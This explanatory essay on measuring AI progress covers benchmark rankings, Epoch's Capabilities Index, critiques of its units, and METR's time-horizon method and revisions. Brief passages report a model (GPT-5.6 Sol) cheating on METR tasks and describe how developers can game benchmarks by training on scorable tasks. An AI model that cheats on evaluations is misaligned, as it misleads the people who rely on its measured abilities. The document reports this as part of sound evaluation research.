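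Hardt makes this case in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. For years, researchers developed image-recognition models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks. Models that did better on it generally did better on ImageNet, a much larger and more detailed set. Researchers then built ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as before, although the percentage scores did not carry over between datasets.

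Rankings can even survive wrong answers. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken so that every model fails them. Model A can solve 80% of the sound tasks and model B can solve 70%:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sound tasks solved | 80% | 70% |
| Score if both fail every broken task | 56% | 49% |
| Score if B has memorised the expected answers to half the broken tasks | 56% | 64% |

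Both scores in the middle row are far too low, but A is still ahead. Hardt's research group found a related result for tests whose answers come from unreliable people. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, it is best to collect only one answer per question, because a fixed budget then covers more questions, which improves a ranking more than cleaner answers would.

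The last row shows a weakness in this defence. The ImageNot comparison worked because every design was trained on the same data. Language models are trained on different data, which outsiders cannot inspect, so a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt recommends giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. This is a good way to address unequal preparation, but outsiders can do it only with models that developers allow others to train.

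A ranking also doesn't show how good the best model is. It can show that one model is ahead of another, which is useful to a buyer or to a government comparing companies. But judging how close either model is to general AI requires looking at the tasks themselves to see what the models can do.

Burnham argues that if a model does well on a benchmark without cheating, it can do other tasks like the ones in it. A high GPQA score shows that a model can answer self-contained, graduate-level science questions, but GPQA was never meant to show that a model could work as a scientist. Adamczewski agrees in principle but notes that nobody can say exactly which tasks count as similar. This is the main difficulty with using benchmarks to track general AI, where people want to infer something about the widest possible range of tasks. Scale AI states that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show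 expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do independent research.

Unsolved research problems avoid several weaknesses of ordinary tests. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, with solutions that a program can check. Models cannot have memorised the solutions because none exist, and each success is valuable in itself. But failure is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how difficult the problems are. The need for automatic checking also excludes most open questions in mathematics, let alone in other fields. Once someone publishes a solution, that problem no longer tests later models in the same way.

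### What do harder tests cost?

Epoch AI argues that one familiar type of reasoning test is obsolete. These tests used written questions that were easy to grade and that experts could answer within hours but AI could not. Test builders can still make difficult tests if they give up at least one of these features. In one informal experiment, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems which step of the instructions each part first appeared in. The best models scored around 40%. Epoch had no proper human baseline, but people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

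Most alternatives are more expensive. Reviewing each original SWE-bench task three times took 5,097 reviews, and the later audit added at least 828. Human baselines become expensive as tasks get longer. If a benchmark has 50 tasks that each take a specialist 40 hours, and two people attempt each one, the baseline alone takes 4,000 hours, or $600,000 at $150 an hour. On Epoch's podcast, the host said some recent benchmarks cost millions of dollars to build.

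Answers are also hard to grade when a question has no simple right answer. Language models can grade them cheaply, but Hardt warns that they favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this bias using a small number of human grades. But when the tested model is at least as good as the one judging it, even the best correction leaves people with at least half the grading they would have done without the AI judge.

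Burnham and Adamczewski think the expense of testing is justified. Adamczewski thinks the benefits might keep pace with the rising costs, because knowing AI's limits becomes more valuable as AI can do more. GPQA also shows that a carefully made test can last. It was built in late 2023, before today's reasoning models, and Burnham thinks it took about two years to saturate. Some mathematics tests that were supposed to be hard stopped being hard when OpenAI's o1 arrived.

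Their argument is convincing about money but less so about time. A test that takes six months to build may be too easy by the time it is ready, and more money does not speed up every step. AI can help, and Adamczewski guesses that it doubles his speed, though he stresses that people estimate this badly. AI is less useful for choosing what to test, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also regards as the hard part. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), he writes that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks. Burnham recommends trying a few of the hardest tasks on current models before building the rest. If the models solve them, the builder learns something about AI's abilities without spending months on a test that is too easy.

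## Can many benchmark scores be combined into one scale?

Benchmarks saturate so quickly that none can track progress for long. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. Similarly, o3 is a better model than o1, but both would probably score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older set of pronoun puzzles. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give these examples in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to explain why they combined many benchmarks into one long scale.

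According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the original paper's method to combine results from 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded that paper, and two Google DeepMind researchers helped write it. Epoch owns the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check the calculation.

### How a score becomes a capability

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. A student who gets half marks on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy one. The theory deals with this by estimating the students' abilities and the exams' difficulties together. Epoch treats AI models as the students and benchmarks as the exams:

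expected score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models. The logistic curve *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%:

*σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

| *α*(*C* − *D*) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

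Suppose *α* is 1. A model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so they are three units apart.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows what the slope does by comparing two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming with a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 points to do the same on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

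A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch now reports a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because extreme scores are hard to interpret. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% is a gain of 0.04 units, but going from 98% to 99% is a gain of 0.7, so a single faulty question could make a large difference.

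The scale's starting point and unit size are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius set his scale by the freezing and boiling points of water. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the same two models were at 1.81 and 2.65. It is therefore meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable because 150 is 15% more than 130.

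### How the index compares models that never took the same test

Models from different years often have no benchmark in common, so the index links them through models that took both an older and a newer one. In this invented example, the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | not tested | 0 |
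| Model 2 | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| Model 3 | 88% | 73% | 2 |
| Model 4 | not tested | 95% | 3 |

The old benchmark puts Models 2 and 3 one unit apart. On the new benchmark, they score 27% and 73%, a gap that would equal two units if the slope were 1, so the slope must be 2. The new benchmark's difficulty must be 1.5, halfway between the two models, because one scores as far below 50% as the other scores above it. Model 4's score of 95% then puts it at 3. Models 1 and 4 are therefore three units apart, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

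These links depend on having enough models in common. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. Some of the scores came from outside sources that had tested different models with different harnesses. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any models had done well on them yet.

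### What a single number leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities, but they tested whether one could still be informative and found that to a large extent it was. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their method accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. They built the scale from these same scores, so this is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

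The prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models generally scored above their predictions and several Claude models scored below theirs. Two models can therefore have the same ECI but different strengths. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

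The opposite error matters more for judging how close a model is to general AI. A model could lack an important human ability and still get a high ECI if few of the benchmarks test that ability. The index has no human baseline to reveal such a gap. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calls the ECI "an abstract number" and says that no particular score corresponds to AGI.

### What the logistic curve assumes

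On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% and going from 88% to 95% are both gains of one unit, because each multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A model at 50% succeeds once for every failure, and a model at 73% succeeds about 2.7 times for every failure. At 88% it succeeds about 7 times for every failure, and at 95% about 20 times.

Other curves give different results. One alternative comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. Another is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%:

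| Assumed curve | Gain from 50% to 73% | Gain from 88% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | 1 | about 0.8 |
| Straight line | 1 | about 0.3 |

Ho and colleagues chose an S-shape because benchmark scores usually follow one as models improve. They also tried the straight line, which fitted their data about equally well. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the second gain is as large as the first or less than a third of it.

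Chess officials replaced the normal curve with the logistic curve in their rating system because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmarks have too few reliable scores near 0% and 100% for a similar test of which curve fits better.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Using models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points per year until April 2024 and by about 15 points per year after that. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came around the time developers introduced reasoning models such as o1.

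The size of the acceleration depends on old models about which little is known. Epoch's estimate for GPT-3.5 was 118.6, but the plausible values ranged from 104 to 122, a range equal to more than two years of progress at the speed before the acceleration. Epoch advises caution with estimates from before 2023. Starting the comparison at GPT-4 would also make the acceleration look much sharper, because the best score rose by less than 1.5 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

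Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more thoroughly on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from version 2 of WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted the following months.

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted them best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several curves on which progress keeps accelerating predicted individual measures almost as well, so the data cannot rule out continuing acceleration. The difference matters for forecasting because the two patterns soon diverge.

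The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training models for those conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch may have missed a change.

Epoch points out that the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Companies have made a special effort in these fields, where a computer can check a model's answers and reward correct ones. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check. The three results are also not fully independent, because FrontierMath is part of both the mathematics index and the ECI. They are good evidence that models began to improve faster on mathematics and programming tests, but much weaker evidence that they did so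 across the full range of abilities that general AI requires.

The faster pace has continued. Epoch AI later reported that the best ECI score had risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

### Lewis's objection: the units may not be equal

These speeds are meaningful only if an ECI point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis, then a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, argues in *General capability* (2026) that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. If he is right, nobody can say whether AI is improving faster, let alone how much faster.

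Lewis accepts that benchmarks can rank models. A person who scores higher than another on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics, even if the test is imperfect. Measuring how much better requires a far closer connection between the test and the ability. Running speed helps a footballer, for example, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

The ECI's units depend on the curve that Epoch chose. Lewis compares this to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the scale's designers defined it that way. He considers the choice between the logistic curve and a straight line a minor problem because it would hardly change the overall picture. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, only shifted and stretched.

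The invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that faulty questions limit even a perfect model to 90% on the old benchmark, and that nobody has noticed. Model 3's 88% is then close to the maximum, which puts it much further ahead of Model 2:

| | Gain if the maximum is 100% | Gain if the maximum is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 to Model 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Model 2 to Model 3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Model 3 to Model 4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

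The scores are the same in both columns and fit both assumptions perfectly, but progress is steady under one assumption and almost doubles in speed under the other. Epoch adjusts for limits it knows about, but a benchmark's curve can also differ in ways that nobody has identified.

Even an ideal set of benchmarks would not fully solve the problem. If every benchmark had the same slope, each additional unit of capability would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on all of them. That would give an interval scale, but only for success on benchmark questions. Equal steps on that scale might still not correspond to equal steps in mathematical ability, let alone general ability.

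### Do new benchmarks favour new models?

Lewis also argues that benchmarks depend on the models they measure, because researchers design and choose tests that can separate current models. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, researchers also released many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. If these tests especially suit the new models, the models' ECI scores will rise faster than their general ability.

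He found some evidence for this in Epoch's data. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes that are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, has a relatively shallow slope. METR's time horizon also combines an older kind of short task with longer tasks, and Lewis thinks the longer tasks separate models more sharply. A change in the tests could therefore have produced the acceleration in both measures.

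Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really have steeper slopes, in which case the index corrects for this as intended. Or the older benchmarks may only appear to have shallow slopes because most of the tested models are too good for them. Lewis did not recalculate the index with only the earlier or only the later benchmarks. Scoring each model using only benchmarks that existed before its release would also help. If the acceleration disappeared, his explanation would be much more convincing, although using fewer benchmarks would make the results less certain.

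### Replies to Lewis

Epoch had already conceded part of the objection by describing the ECI's scale as arbitrary and saying that it may change the two fixed points. But changing them would only be like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which doesn't affect whether the units are equal. According to Lewis, Epoch still treats equal gaps in ECI scores as equal differences in capability, or at least in how impressive models are.

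One surprising result suggests that this may be wrong. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, but many people were more impressed by the earlier improvement. They suggest either that people noticed the later improvement less because OpenAI released more models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that there was too little data about the early models. Lewis's explanation is that the method does not produce equal units. Impressions are poor evidence of capability, so their mismatch with the estimate doesn't settle who is right.

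In the comments on the full essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one reader claimed that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis. Another replied that the ECI and time horizons measure the same thing in different units, so steady growth in one is exponential growth in the other. Ho and colleagues did find a close relationship of this kind, but it doesn't answer Lewis's question of whether equal improvements in capability correspond to equal gains in ECI points or in hours.

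A third commenter pointed out that temperature scales had the same problem. Thermometers that work on different principles can give different readings everywhere except at the two points used to calibrate them, and scientists took many years to settle on a standard. Lewis also sees this as a reason for hope. But AI researchers have very few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water, which scientists could use to check their thermometers.

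Lewis's objection is a strong reason not to rely on exact figures, such as the 90% acceleration, but it weakens the broader claim that something changed in 2024 less. He accepts that capability is closer to being proportional to the ECI than to an absurdly stretched version of it. To cancel out a doubling in speed, a point gained after 2024 would have to represent only about half as much capability as a point gained before. That is possible, but nobody has shown it. This matters in practice because, as Globaia reports, METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI when it assessed whether AI was speeding up research at the company.

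### What the order of models can show

If only the order of the models is reliable, the acceleration claim fails. Stretching some parts of the vertical axis and compressing others can turn a steadily rising curve into a straight line, or a straight line into a curve that speeds up or slows down, without changing the order of any two models.

The order of the models is still enough to compare some gaps. GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5 rank in that order, so the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is larger than the gap between o1 and o3, which lies inside it. The order also shows that reasoning models moved ahead of other models. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, has a higher ECI than GPT-4.5, which came out two months later and was the best non-reasoning model on Epoch's list.

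The order of the models also shows how many months one developer is behind another. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has an ECI of 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to exceed that score, in March, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind. Allowing for the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score, the delay was between three and seven months. The delay would be the same on any scale that kept the models in the same order.

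The ECI can also be used to forecast benchmark scores, whether or not its units are equal. Given Epoch's published slopes and difficulties, a model with an ECI of 160 should score about 96% on ARC-AGI and 76% on WeirdML. If the ECI keeps rising as it has, forecasters can use the trend to predict when models will reach such scores. But they cannot infer that two future gains of 10 points will be equally large advances in capability.

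Measuring the speed of progress requires units that have meaning outside the test, such as hours or money. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad choice. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is.

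## Can progress be measured by how long tasks take people?

METR measures AI progress in hours, a unit that means the same thing outside a test as in it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Like the ECI, it can compare models that are too far apart in ability for any one benchmark.

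A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often misread it as the time a model spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original suite had 170 of them, including these:

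| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

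METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without a valid timing, METR uses an expert's estimate.

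Next, the model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's staff look for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task:

success rate = *σ*(*β* × log₂(*h* / *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, *β* is the slope, and *σ* is the same logistic curve that the ECI uses. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50%.

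On the original suite, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the slope. An 80% success rate means four successes for every failure, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Going from 289 minutes to 27 takes 3.42 halvings. The slope is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling, so the odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles.

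| Task length | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. A 99% success rate means 99 successes for every failure, and the natural logarithm of 99 is 4.60. Dividing that by the slope gives 11.3 halvings, which reduces the horizon from 289 minutes to about seven seconds.

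METR's data cannot support that figure, which depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested several alternatives to the logistic curve. One of them, the Weibull curve, which statisticians use to model how long things survive, predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic curve. A Weibull curve through the same two points, 289 and 27 minutes, puts the 99% horizon at about two and a half seconds. A Cauchy curve, which allows for many more failures on very easy tasks, puts it below a billionth of a billionth of a second.

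Choosing between these curves would take far more data. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The original suite had only 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

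### The trend and its revisions

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. If the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original task suite in January. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring program made mistakes.

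| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of at least 8 hours | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

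Changing the task suite changed the measured gap between the same two models. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend.

In March 2026, METR removed a penalty for steep slopes that it had mistakenly included in its analysis. The penalty had made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty cut their 50% horizons by up to 20%.

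Fitting a logistic curve can overstate a model's 50% horizon when the model unexpectedly fails easy tasks. These failures flatten the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, instead of failing some, its estimated 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

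The confidence intervals are wider than any of these corrections. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. Lee points out that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ended. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

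METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol three horizons, each based on a different way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, of which five succeed honestly, two succeed by cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if METR drops the attempts that involved cheating. If cheating raised the odds of success this much at every task length, and the slope were the same as Claude Opus 4.5's, counting cheating as success would give a horizon about four times as long as counting it as failure.

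The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon because it depends on the ratios between the horizons of models that are far apart. According to Lee, GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's was 12 hours, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were only six hours, the doubling time would rise only to 5.4 months. An error that multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time.

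Even an accurately measured past trend can fit very different forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the results from Time Horizon 1.1, and all four matched the data about equally well. On average, one curve reaches a time horizon of a month in November 2027 and another in September 2028, while a third levels off and almost never reaches a month. A METR researcher replied that the results from 2019 onwards would probably favour steady exponential growth or something slightly faster. When the author added the older models, the curves still matched the data about equally well.

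### METR's update of November 2026

Earlier in the year, a METR researcher had warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to build software tasks long enough for the models expected by December. On 20 November, METR published results from a new suite of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. The suite adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's account. The update also includes a capability index called the MCI.

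The new doubling time is reportedly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This falls between the two estimates in Time Horizon 1.1, which were 89 days for the period since 2024 and 131 days for the period since 2023. Because the estimates are based on different tasks and models, comparing them does not show whether progress has sped up or slowed down. All three put the recent doubling time at about three to four and a half months, well below the original estimate of seven months.

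The uncertainty remains wide, and according to the post's full title, capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the lengths of the longest tasks are estimates, because paying several specialists to spend weeks on each task would be extremely expensive. When METR compared its earlier estimates with actual timings, it concluded that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 40 hours could therefore take 10 hours or 160.

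The most informative results for general AI come from tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, though this second-hand summary may omit a milder verdict on the best ones. How poorly the models did also depends on how many useful evaluations people would produce under the same conditions. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

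MIT Technology Review links this weakness to training, where nobody can quickly check whether a model has chosen a good research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

### Do the tasks resemble other work?

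Gary Marcus objects that the chart covers only software. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that a 16-hour horizon does not mean a model can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours. METR agrees, and found in follow-up work that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. METR estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

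METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, so software may be a fair guide to the pace of progress elsewhere, though it is a poor guide to how long a task AI can complete there. For general AI, the field where AI has the shortest time horizon matters at least as much as the one where it has the longest.

Marcus also considers a 50% success rate too low, because a tool that fails half the time is often useless. METR accepts that some work needs a success rate of at least 98%. Its 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate to its 50% horizons but were about five times shorter in the original study. The 80% figures are also uncertain. METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reanalysis that compared growth curves put it at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but at less than one minute for a task chosen at random. A statistician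 who works with METR built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

Automatic scoring makes the tasks unlike most jobs. A program must be able to check the work, which leaves less room for judgement. The tasks also involve no cooperation or competition with others, resources are rarely limited, and a single mistake seldom has severe consequences. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, uses Kwa and colleagues' own list of these differences to argue that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers.

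Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is good evidence that progress is not limited to the tidiest tasks. However, even the messy tasks were scored automatically, and METR later found that models' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, companies' data from daily work also suggest that models do worse in practice than automatic scores indicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents complete only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

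Developers can train models on tasks that a program can score. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) argues that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests, and that just 14 tasks "ruled AI discourse in 2025". METR keeps most of its tasks private, but developers can still train on similar ones. Its staff admit that a scorable task will overstate real ability unless it is more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

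A few tasks can change a model's result considerably. When METR left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to seven. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 may simply be unusually good at this kind of work. Even so, a buyer interested in other kinds of work would have learned little from the extra five hours.

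### Who are the people, and what do they know?

The professionals METR times are skilled but new to each project. When METR tried the method on real problems in its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that METR lists at two hours might therefore take an experienced colleague between seven and 24 minutes. METR recommends comparing the models with a new employee or a freelancer. Matching one is still a useful ability, but it doesn't show that a model could replace a company's experienced programmers.

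METR uses only successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes people, and people failed often. In the original study, they succeeded in 286 of the 558 timed attempts on HCAST, the main set of longer tasks. Leaving out those who gave up makes a task look shorter, since they would probably have needed more time than those who finished. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

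*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the failed attempts included and found horizons 28–47% longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Whether stronger people did the harder tasks remains untested because the necessary data are not public. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower.

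Noise in the task lengths has the opposite effect. When estimates are uncertain, the longest ones are likely to be long partly because someone overestimated them. METR calculates that correcting for this could reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. The two corrections might roughly cancel out, but nobody has calculated them together.

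Since people fail at some tasks too, it is unclear whether models should have to meet the same success rate at every task length. Suppose people complete 40% of 20-hour tasks and a model completes 45%. The model does better than people, yet its 50% horizon is below 20 hours. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for this reason that METR's trends probably understate how quickly AI is approaching human level in software. It concedes that better human data is needed, because the estimated horizons change greatly with the choice of baseline.

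### Does length make a task difficult?

The simplest explanation for the curve is that longer tasks contain more steps, and each step is another chance to fail. This fits with Kwa and colleagues attributing the progress mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. METR excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat something. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

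But accumulated slips cannot be the whole explanation. If Claude Opus 4.5 had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, so it failed more short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. Some tasks must be difficult for reasons largely unrelated to their length.

GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. For most of these tasks, knowing which task it was would predict GPT-5's success much better than knowing how long it takes people.

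Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 models, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Longer tasks were clearly harder overall, but difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a measured example of the unequal units Lewis warned about. Their curve was also better than METR's at predicting results that had not been used to fit it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

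Other measures of task size can be unrelated to whether a model succeeds. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark uses freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly reflect how many hours it takes, but OpenAI found that price did not predict whether a model would succeed, and METR's staff do not know why.

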